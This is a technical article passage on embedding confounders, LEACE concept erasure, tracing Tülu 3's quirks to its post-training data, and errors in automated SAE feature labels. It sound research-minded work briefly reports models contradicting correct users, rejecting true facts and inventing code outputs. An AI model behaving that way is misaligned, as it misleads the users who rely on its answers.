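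Which traces a model picks up depends on its training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that search models trained on queries with labeled relevant passages nearly always favor passages written by a language model over comparable human ones, while general-purpose embedding models show mixed preferences. Post-training data often mixes human and machine writing, so a cluster could in principle form around whether a human or a machine wrote the answers.

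Fan and colleagues describe the problem by writing an embedding x as a sum of parts:

$$x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + \varepsilon$$

Here z is the content the analyst cares about, c is whatever known nuisance the analyst wants to ignore, such as source or language, u is any nuisance nobody has recorded, and ε is noise. The matrices B turn each part into coordinates of the embedding. The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their embeddings, and multiplying out the sums gives

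$$x_0^{\top}x_1 = z_0^{\top}\Gamma_{zz}z_1 + z_0^{\top}\Gamma_{zc}c_1 + c_0^{\top}\Gamma_{cz}z_1 + c_0^{\top}\Gamma_{cc}c_1 + \dots$$

where Γ_zc is short for B_z⊤B_c, and so on. Only the first term compares content with content. The fourth makes two tweets similar because both are tweets. The second and third compare the content of one text with the source of the other. If tweets as a whole lie slightly toward the immigration side of the space, for example, then any tweet will look a little like any text on immigration, whatever the tweet is about.

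A toy embedding with two coordinates shows how k-means can group texts by format instead of topic. Let the first coordinate be 1 for immigration and −1 for health care, and the second 2 for a bill and −2 for a tweet. An immigration bill is then (1, 2), a health bill (−1, 2) and an immigration tweet (1, −2). The two bills have a dot product of −1 + 4 = 3, while the two immigration texts have 1 − 4 = −3. With equal numbers of each kind of text, k-means with two clusters will separate bills from tweets, because the texts differ most in the second coordinate. Without that coordinate, the dot products would be −1 and 1, and the clusters would follow the topics.

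### Erasing a known source

An analyst who knows where each text came from can remove information about the source from the embeddings before clustering. Fan and colleagues do this with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced.

The method works because a linear predictor multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its average output for bills depends only on their average embedding. If bills and tweets have the same average embedding, no linear predictor of the source can have a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores the text. Belrose and colleagues proved this for all convex losses, including the logistic loss used for most probes. They also proved the converse, that when the averages differ, some linear predictor does better than a constant. Making the averages equal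 is therefore necessary and sufficient to remove all linear information about the source.

Many transformations would do that, including one that maps every text to the same point. LEACE is the one that moves the embeddings the least, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x-\mu)$$

Working from right to left, LEACE subtracts the overall average μ and then applies W, which "whitens" the data by stretching and rotating it until it varies equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened data is correlated with the source, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. What remains is the part of the embedding that goes with the source, and LEACE subtracts it from x. With only two sources, the formula simplifies to

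$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where δ is the average embedding of the bills minus that of the tweets and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The fraction estimates how bill-like an embedding is, and LEACE moves the text by that amount along the line between the two averages. In the toy example δ is (0, 4), so LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero and leaves the first alone.

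Fan and colleagues tested LEACE with ten embedding models on two kinds of task, the first of which was clustering. They took newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that experts had sorted into 21 policy topics, and ran k-means with 21 clusters. They then measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. For bills and newspaper articles embedded with MiniLM, a small and popular model, erasing the source with LEACE raised purity from 0.346 to 0.507. Purity rose for all ten models on every combination of sources, but for one multilingual model it rose only from 0.289 to 0.290 on executive orders and newspapers. Even at a purity of 0.507, about half the texts are in a cluster where another topic is more common.

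The second task was to find a text's counterpart in another source or language. For summaries of Swiss court decisions in German and Italian, erasure raised Recall@1, the share of texts whose correct counterpart ranked first, from 18 to 83 percent for the model E5-large and from 0.3 to 2.3 percent for the small, English-centered MiniLM. Erasing the language can uncover shared meaning that a multilingual model has already encoded, but it can't add meaning that the embedding lacks.

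This kind of search improved most where a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings. With German and French court summaries, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. K-means is also most likely to group texts by language instead of subject in this situation, because it places its centers to reduce squared distances, which gives the largest differences the most weight.

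LEACE needs a label for every text and removes only what the labels describe. It also failed to help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few. Fan and colleagues found no loss of quality when they applied their erasers to other benchmarks, but they acknowledge that erasure can distort the remaining content, depending on how content and source are related.

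### When source and subject go together

These tests were favorable in this respect because each Swiss decision exists in every language, so the German texts as a group cover the same subjects as the Italian ones. In post-training data, style usually varies with subject, because developers collect separate datasets to teach coding, refusals and mathematics, each with its own authors, templates and formatting.

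The toy example changes a lot if bills are mostly about immigration and tweets are mostly about health. The table below shows the proportions for 100 texts. The average bill is now (0.6, 2) and the average tweet is (−0.6, −2), so δ is (1.2, 4) and LEACE changes both coordinates. The second coordinate becomes zero for every text, and the last column shows the new value of the first.

| Text | Number | Embedding before | First coordinate after LEACE |
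|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration bill | 40 | (1, 2) | 0.4 |
| Health bill | 10 | (−1, 2) | −1.6 |
| Immigration tweet | 10 | (1, −2) | 1.6 |
| Health tweet | 40 | (−1, −2) | −0.4 |

LEACE has worked as intended, since bills and tweets both average zero. K-means with two clusters will also do better than before, because all the immigration texts are now above zero and all the health texts below. But the average gap between the two subjects has shrunk from 2 to 1.28, and an immigration bill is now closer to a health tweet (0.8 away) than to an immigration tweet (1.2 away). Texts on the same subject also still differ by source, so k-means with four clusters instead of two would separate the sources perfectly.

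He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose an eraser leaves no linear trace of the source within either subject, so that immigration texts have the same average embedding, m_I, whether they are bills or tweets, and health texts likewise have m_H. If π is the share of a source's texts that are about immigration, the overall averages of the two sources differ by

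$$\bar x_{\text{bills}}-\bar x_{\text{tweets}} = (\pi_{\text{bills}}-\pi_{\text{tweets}})\,(m_I-m_H)$$

In the example, the first factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. LEACE makes the left side zero, so the second factor would also have to be zero, and the embeddings would lose the linear difference between immigration and health. When source and subject are associated, an eraser that makes the overall averages equal therefore either removes the linear signal for the subject or leaves traces of the source within subjects.

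He and colleagues work with medical images, but the algebra is the same for text. On chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE had erased the tube from the embeddings, classifiers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. In the toy example, that would put every immigration text at 1 and every health text at −1, the ideal result. But TC-LEACE needs subject labels as well as source labels, and an analyst clustering texts to find their subjects doesn't have subject labels.

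### Erasure without labels

Many training sets no longer record where each text came from. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to erase a nuisance variable without having labels for it. One of their methods runs k-means on the embeddings and gives LEACE the cluster numbers instead of source labels. The method chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are.

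They tested this on 2,784 short summaries of Swiss court decisions, each in German, French and Italian. They did not give the algorithm the language labels or the number of languages, yet erasing its clusters worked exactly as well as erasing the true languages. With either set of labels, the share of texts whose counterpart appeared in the top ten search results rose from 49 to 97 percent. To measure how much of the language remained, they used the AUC of linear classifiers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which fell from 0.999 to 0.577 with both sets of labels. Results were similar for articles of Swiss law.

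This success is also a warning against reading clusters as subjects. The data contained every decision once in each of three languages, so differences in subject could not have produced the split. K-means separated the texts by language because language was the largest difference between them. Most people would notice that a cluster is entirely in Italian, but they are less likely to notice that all its texts came from one vendor or that the same language model wrote them.

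The method did less well when the clusters didn't match the nuisance. With MiniLM embeddings of US Supreme Court summaries from three websites, the clusters had almost nothing to do with the website, and the linear AUC after erasure was still 0.950, compared with 0.611 using the true labels. With another embedding model, the same texts gave 0.699 and 0.615, respectively. Whether clusters follow the source thus depends on the embedding model as well as the texts. An analyst can't assume that the biggest clusters reflect either a nuisance or the subject, and erasing clusters that follow the subject would remove the information the analyst wants.

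Kiepura and colleagues also used SAE features to choose what to erase. On the policy texts, this removed more source information than erasing k-means clusters did (a linear AUC of 0.713 against 0.879), but the topic clusters were less pure (0.263 against 0.320). Deleting the directions of greatest variation until the embeddings had moved equally far removed slightly more source information than using the SAE features did. The SAE therefore seems to have worked by changing more of the embedding, with little sign that it located the source more precisely.

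Even the best linear erasure leaves a lot of information that nonlinear classifiers can use. After LEACE with the true language labels, a small neural network could still identify the language of the Swiss court summaries with an AUC of 0.923. The toy table shows how this can happen. A logistic regression trained on its last column would learn nothing about the source because the averages are equal, but a classifier that can use several cutoffs would be right every time because bills and tweets alternate along the line. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that two other linear methods, INLP and R-LACE, have the same weakness. Stronger erasure is possible, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a method built against nonlinear classifiers loses useful information as it removes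 the unwanted kind.

How much the remaining traces matter depends on the purpose. The Swiss searches improved greatly even though the language could still be recovered. But if a linear probe fails to find the source, an analyst still can't conclude that the clusters are free of source effects. Comparing the mix of sources in each cluster is a more direct check. Kiepura and colleagues studied only language and source, so it is an open question how well label-free erasure would work on writing style.

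### When the model responds to style

So far, style and source have been nuisances because they hide the subject, which is what the political scientist wants to find. Someone explaining a model's behavior has to consider style as a possible cause, because the model may have learned to respond to it.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give an example of style as a cause. An instructor wants to know how to write a course description that will attract more students. The subject of her course is fixed, say Bayesian statistics, so she can change only the style of the description. Subject is the confounder here, because some subjects draw more students however their descriptions are written. A researcher with the opposite question could use the same records and embeddings, but would want to remove the style and keep the subject.

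The most detailed cases for language models come from Murray, Qi and colleagues' *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). They argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behavior, and that a model also learns accidental patterns in each chunk. They mostly study Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) post-trained and released with all of its data.

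To find odd behaviors, they first built a search tool called SURF. It starts from short descriptions of prompts, called attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and the model under study answers them. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for a given failure, such as writing code that nobody asked for. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and makes their attributes more likely to appear in the next round. An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the saved prompts that contain it, so an attribute in two prompts that scored 90 and 70 is four times as likely to appear again as one found only in a prompt that scored 40.

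By the end of such a search, 47 percent of Tülu 3's answers contained inappropriate code and 85 percent contradicted a user who was right. These figures come from prompts that SURF had selected because they caused failures, so they don't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use. The failures do seem to be more than accidents, because most of the prompts that Murray and colleagues reworded still caused them at a similar rate.

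In one failure, Tülu 3 tended to write code when a prompt used formal vocabulary, even if the request had nothing to do with programming. A second tool, TURF, searches the SFT data for the source of such a failure.

To prepare the data for TURF, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training response. Murray and colleagues then embed every attribute and use k-means to sort the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so "informal tone" and "casual register" should end up in the same cluster. They had first tried embedding whole prompts, but meaning and form were then hard to separate. With ten short phrases per prompt, the formality of a request can be embedded separately from its subject. TURF gives style its own clusters, whereas LEACE removes style so that the clusters can follow the subject.

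The tracing itself takes one failing prompt and its response, and has four steps:

1. A language model that doesn't know what the failure is describes the response in ten attributes. A second model, which does know, picks the three most responsible for it. For the unwanted code, one was "The response provides extensive code examples".
2. TURF finds the 1,000 response attributes in the training data whose embeddings are closest to the chosen one.
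3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each of the 25,000 clusters occurs among their attributes. This is the cluster's hit count.
4. It assigns the ten attributes of the failing prompt to their nearest clusters and names the one with the highest hit count as the trigger.

For the unwanted code, the winning attribute was "The query employs highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits out of 1,000.

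### What 831 hits can show

TURF started from responses full of code and looked at their prompts, so a hit count of 831 suggests that about 83 percent of prompts with code answers are formal. This does not establish that formal wording signals code, which would require comparing the share of formal prompts that have code answers with the share among other prompts. Both shares depend on the base rate, which is how common formal prompts are in the data as a whole.

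Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, list 939,344 prompts in the SFT data. The two main coding datasets have 107,276 and 34,999, together about 15 percent. If these were the only prompts with code answers, and if the 1,000 retrieved responses were typical of them, the 831 hits would be compatible with all of the following:

| Formal prompts in the whole dataset | Code answers among formal prompts | Code answers among other prompts |
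|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 83% | 15% | 15% |
| 90% | 14% | 26% |

The hit count is 831 in every row. In the first row, formal wording is a strong sign that the answer will contain code. In the third it doesn't help predict code, and in the last it is a sign that code is less likely.

The appendix of *Chunky Post-Training* defines the hit count as a plain sum and never divides it by the size of the cluster. In its example, a model was asked to explain a sorting algorithm without code and wrote code anyway. The cluster for mentioning a programming concept had 847 hits, the one for mentioning Python had 312, and the one for writing in Korean had 3. Those three hits could be unusually many or unusually few, depending on whether one prompt in 10,000 or one in ten is in Korean.

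This is easy to fix, because k-means has already assigned every prompt attribute to a cluster. Murray and colleagues could compare each cluster's hit count with its count for 1,000 randomly chosen responses. They would need to check the number of hits as well as the ratio, since a tiny cluster can have a high ratio based on only two or three prompts.

The base rate for formal vocabulary probably isn't close to 83 percent. With some 9.4 million prompt attributes in 25,000 clusters, the average cluster holds fewer than 400. Very large clusters are likely for phrases that fit almost any prompt, such as "The query is in English", but "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" is more specific. Murray and colleagues also report that the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, with 85 percent of these occurrences in the larger coding dataset, CodeAlpaca, which has only 11 percent of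 the prompts. That is roughly 16 occurrences per 1,000 prompts in CodeAlpaca and 0.4 per 1,000 elsewhere, a ratio of more than 40. So there is good evidence that elaborate words and code go together in this data, though most of it comes from the word count.

Another case shows how badly raw hit counts can rank explanations. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. TURF traced this to prompts that ask who created an AI model, with 212 hits, only a quarter as many as for formal vocabulary. But the data has just 220 prompts about the model's identity, or 0.02 percent of the total. If the cluster consists mainly of these, 212 hits is about 900 times what chance would produce, and the count couldn't have been much higher.

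Even with a base rate, the comparison would show only that formal wording and code occur together in the training data. The formal wording might have caused Tülu 3 to learn to write code, or the people who wrote the coding prompts might just have written formally.

### Changing the style and keeping the subject

Murray and colleagues tested some of their other cases by experiment, including one about SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, but it sometimes writes SymPy code and then invents the output. The likely source is NuminaMath, a dataset that makes up 6.8 percent of the SFT data. About 65 percent of its responses use SymPy. LaTeX, the notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23 percent of its prompts, compared with a base rate of 0.07 percent in the other mathematics datasets. Even if those datasets were together ten times as large as NuminaMath, it would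 still supply about 97 percent of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX.

The researchers took questions from another collection and added LaTeX without changing what they asked. For example, "1,000,000" became "$1,000,000$", with a LaTeX command in front of the question. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50 percent (the main text reports this as a rise in LaTeX use, but the figure shows SymPy), and its accuracy fell because the outputs it invented were often wrong. The effect persisted through the later training stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

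Because the mathematical content stayed the same, the change in notation must have caused the change in behavior. An analyst who treated notation as surface style and stripped it from the embeddings would have removed the trigger. NuminaMath seems the most likely place for the model to have learned this, but the experiment doesn't prove it, since nobody retrained the model without that data.

Some of Tülu 3's data-extraction prompts contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and ask for a one-word answer. In a similar experiment, Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in this style, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14 percent. The responses of Qwen2-7B, a model with different post-training, hardly changed, so the effect on Tülu 3 probably didn't arise just because the new style made the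 questions harder to understand.

The researchers changed the training data to find out what it contributes. Tülu 3's data includes CoCoNot, about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users. About 250 of them are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that reject the premise. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true premises. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that Franklin did not invent it.

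Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the number of these rejections and the number of true invention questions with correct answers. Removing rejections and adding true cases each made the models less likely to reject true facts, and all of the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false ones. Adding true cases is the more informative change because it keeps every rejection and changes only what the form of the question predicts, so the models must have been using the form as a signal.

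When the researchers also left out the rest of CoCoNot, the models contradicted users less in general. Those 10,700 or so prompts had therefore contributed too, though most of them don't ask about inventions. Citing only the question format, or only pushback, would have left out part of the cause. These experiments covered only SFT. In Tülu 3's released checkpoints, the later stages strengthened some learned patterns and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no rule for predicting which.

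Their clearest result concerns a purposeless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its answers to two-part mathematics problems. The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples, including the answers to 93 percent of the prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. Models trained on the same data without the phrase never used it. Rosser and Lee saw the opposite with bold type, which OLMo 3 kept using after they removed it from their SFT data. This may be because bold type is common in the data a model trains on before SFT, while this closing phrase on two-part problems is not.

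A behavior may clearly depend on wording without following a style that anyone can name. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes denied correct sums. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5=7?", but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or to a version with 2+5 in parentheses. The researchers found no clear pattern. A language model asked to label the failing prompts would probably write something like "asks whether a simple sum is correct", which fits the prompts Haiku answered correctly just as well.

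### Telling a confounder from a cause

Suppose an analyst wants the clusters to follow subjects more closely, and applies LEACE to the Tülu 3 prompts with dataset names as the source labels. Most of the LaTeX in mathematics prompts comes from NuminaMath, and most of the formal vocabulary comes from CodeAlpaca, so erasing the source will weaken both styles in the embeddings. If one of these styles triggers the invented SymPy output, the clusters may no longer reveal it. If formal vocabulary merely accompanies coding questions, erasing it removes a false lead. No method of clustering the training data can determine which is true, because in both cases the data contains the same formal prompts paired with answers full of code.

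A test on the finished model can show whether formal wording makes it answer with code. The analyst writes several hundred requests unrelated to programming, each in a plain and a formal version, and counts how often the model answers with code. If it does so for 20 percent of the formal versions and 2 percent of the plain ones, formal wording triggers the behavior. The test doesn't show whether the model learned this from the coding prompts or from other data.

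To find out, the analyst has to break the link between style and subject in the training data. The analyst uses a language model to rewrite the coding prompts in plain language, leaves the code answers unchanged, and trains a second model from the same starting point. A third model should train on coding prompts that the same language model has reworded but kept equally formal, because machine rewriting leaves its own traces in the text. All three models then answer the formal requests that don't call for code.

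If unwanted code falls from 20 percent to 3 percent with the plain prompts but stays at 20 with the reworded formal ones, the formal style of the coding prompts was a cause, and erasing it from the embeddings would have hidden the explanation. If all three models stay at 20 percent, the behavior did not need that style and may come from the code answers themselves or from an earlier stage of training. If both rewritten versions lower the rate to 3 percent, something about the rewriting is responsible, and the test needs repeating with a different method. Deleting the coding datasets would be simpler than rewriting them, but it would remove both the formal wording and the code, so either could explain a drop in unwanted code.

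## How automated feature labels are made and how they go wrong

SAEs and clustering algorithms produce features and groups that have numbers but no names. A concept explanation needs a name, so someone has to decide that feature 9463 stands for coffee or that cluster 212 contains flattery. Because one SAE can have tens of thousands of features, a language model usually does the naming. The short description it writes is called an automated label.

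### How a language model names a feature

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of other texts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the labels with the most confident scores.

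Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to SAE features. The procedure now in use follows Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*:

1. Run a large body of text (they used ten million tokens) through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the active tokens.
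3. Have a language model, the explainer, read the excerpts and write a short label.
4. Give the label and some new excerpts to a second model, the judge. In a "detection" test, the judge decides whether each excerpt activates the feature. In a "fuzzing" test, some tokens are already marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places.

A label's score is the share of correct answers, usually on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts. In one comparison, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for random labels.

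Later work has mostly kept the same basic method and changed the details. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. It uses two models from different companies to write labels and test each other's.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, sort most labeling errors into two kinds. A label is too broad if it also covers inputs that don't activate the feature, and too narrow if it leaves out inputs that do. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" covers all three pets, so its recall, the share of activating inputs it covers, is perfect. But only half the images it covers activate the neuron, so its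 precision is 50 percent. The label "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat.

Paulo and colleagues give an example of a label that is too broad. One feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B is active mostly on phrases like "this is" in explanatory sentences. Its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", a description that fits a verb in almost any paragraph. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the judge saw which words were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

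Narrow labels often result from showing the explainer only a feature's strongest activations. For one feature, the strongest examples were all about buffers, and the explainer labeled it as something that separates or shields one thing from another. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activations, its label also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74. If the judge had also been given only the strongest examples, the narrower label would probably have looked excellent.

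Sampling the whole range of activations can also make a label worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples produced a clear label that scored 0.89. The wider sample produced a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. People also find weak activations hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people four excerpts that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

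Some labels name a concept even though the feature responds to a string of letters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled. One feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it and asked the model to complete a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. A "Morocco" feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Coffee comes up far more often than coffins in most text, so the few dozen examples used to write a label might not include any coffins.

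A feature can also have several meanings, which researchers call polysemanticity. A label that describes only one of them is too narrow. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph. They leave open whether the feature combines several concepts or the explainer failed to identify that it responds to the word "exposure". They chose their cases by hand, so these don't show how common such errors are.

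*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check of some of its labels. Language models turned the labels into search patterns, and the researchers compared the matches with the features' activity. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper also explains how such errors escape notice. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", the explainer will probably label the feature "the name Tom", and the judge will find no mistakes.

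### How a score of 92.5 percent can hide a poor label

Even if the data contains the exceptions, the usual scores may not show how broad a label is. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million texts. Its label has a sensitivity, or recall, of 90 percent, so it fits 900 of those 1,000. The label's specificity is 95 percent, so it correctly excludes 95 percent of the inactive texts.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
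|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Label doesn't fit | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 92.5 percent. But only 900 of the 50,850 texts that the label fits activate the feature, a precision of 1.8 percent. Precision is this low because the 5 percent error rate applies to the texts that don't activate the feature, which outnumber those that do by 999 to 1.

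The usual test hides this because it uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts. With 100 of each, the label would fit about 90 active texts and five inactive ones, so its precision would seem to be 95 percent. The example isn't extreme, since Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of their data.

A larger test would help, because 100 inactive texts are too few to measure specificity closely enough. The label would need a specificity of about 99.91 percent for even half the texts it selects to activate the feature. A label with 99 percent specificity would have a precision of only 8 percent, yet more than a third of the time it would make no mistakes on 100 random inactive texts.

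Oikarinen and colleagues checked which measures can detect this problem. They took correct labels, doubled the number of inputs each one covered by adding random extra inputs, and checked whether the score fell. For a perfect label of the feature above, this would mean adding 1,000 inactive texts. Balanced accuracy would barely move, from 100 to 99.95 percent, while the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would drop from 1 to 0.67. Of the 18 measures they studied, only five passed both this test and the opposite one, in which they removed half of each label's inputs: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, balanced accuracy and the widely used AUC failed to penalize labels that were too broad.

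Switching to F1 isn't enough if the test still contains equal numbers of active and inactive texts. The label in the table would have an F1 of 0.92 on such a test but 0.03 on the full million texts. The analyst has to keep the natural proportions in the test or restore them when computing the score, here by giving each inactive text 999 times the weight of an active one.

### Features that miss part of their concept

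Sometimes a label describes a feature's active texts well, but the feature stays inactive on other texts just like them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied how often this happens. They define feature sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. This differs from the sensitivity of a label, which is the share of the feature's active texts that the label covers.

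To keep bad labels from affecting the result, they didn't use labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated it. In early trials, adding the automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because some labels were too general.

Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3 percent of the time. It would score 0.2 or less under once in 10,000 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

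Tian and colleagues also checked whether the generated texts were similar to a feature's known examples. Annotators compared texts with the examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83 percent for texts that did activate it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than the generated texts. But the study kept only features that were fairly common and stayed active when the excerpts were shortened, which excluded about 79 percent of features in SAEs of this size. The results may differ for features that are rare or depend on a long context.

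Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One likely reason is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) identified in features that track a word's first letter. SAEs are trained to keep few features active at once. The word "snake" should activate both a "starts with S" feature and a "snake" feature, but the SAE can use one fewer if the "snake" feature also encodes the first letter and the general feature stays off. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a "starts with S" feature that is active on 95 percent of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5 percent. A label that listed every exception would be accurate but would no longer describe a concept.

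In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines this as one feature roughly equaling the union of several others that have almost no overlap. Splitting can be useful if the parts are meaningful, such as algebra and geometry within mathematics. But *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a split in Gemma 2 9B that seems arbitrary. One feature is active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", and the other is active only on "state". Each label seemed accurate to an expert who read it separately, and the expert noticed the gap only when comparing the two features.

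### Many features under one label

Even an accurate label may not identify a particular feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analyzed the labels that human experts had given to 722 features of two models for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

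McCann measures the resulting ambiguity in bits, where each bit of information halves the number of candidates. Picking one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. The average number still missing after someone reads the label is

$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

where N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that share label a. A unique label adds nothing to the sum, while "plural nouns" leaves log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, for each of its features. The average came to 2.85 bits, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven features.

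The usual test of a label compares texts that activate the feature with random texts that don't, so "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features even though they differ. According to the experts' notes, some respond mainly in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages.

The 82.1 percent figure probably doesn't apply to other sets of features. Nearly all the most common labels concern number, gender or verb agreement, and McCann notes that the experts labeled many Gemma features in the same conceptual area. Some of the repetition may be harmless, because a model can represent the same concept in successive layers. McCann expects automated labels to be worse but didn't measure them.

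Automated labels can be ambiguous even when their wording differs. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across Llama's 32 layers. Only three had exactly the same label, and those three behaved differently. Five features in a single layer had labels ranging from "mentions of coffee and related terms" to "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers picked ten terms that fit each of these five labels especially well. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms. A developer who chose among these features by their labels would often have picked the wrong one.

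### Sorting the failures of 16,384 features

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy, and one low score can't tell them apart. Kim and colleagues therefore built a system, also called DECODE, to help people diagnose the cause. It shows a feature's active texts alongside labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Experts sort some features by hand, and a classifier learns from their choices and sorts the rest. Three researchers each spent about two hours on the same SAE, with these results:

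| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the active texts | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The active texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
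| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

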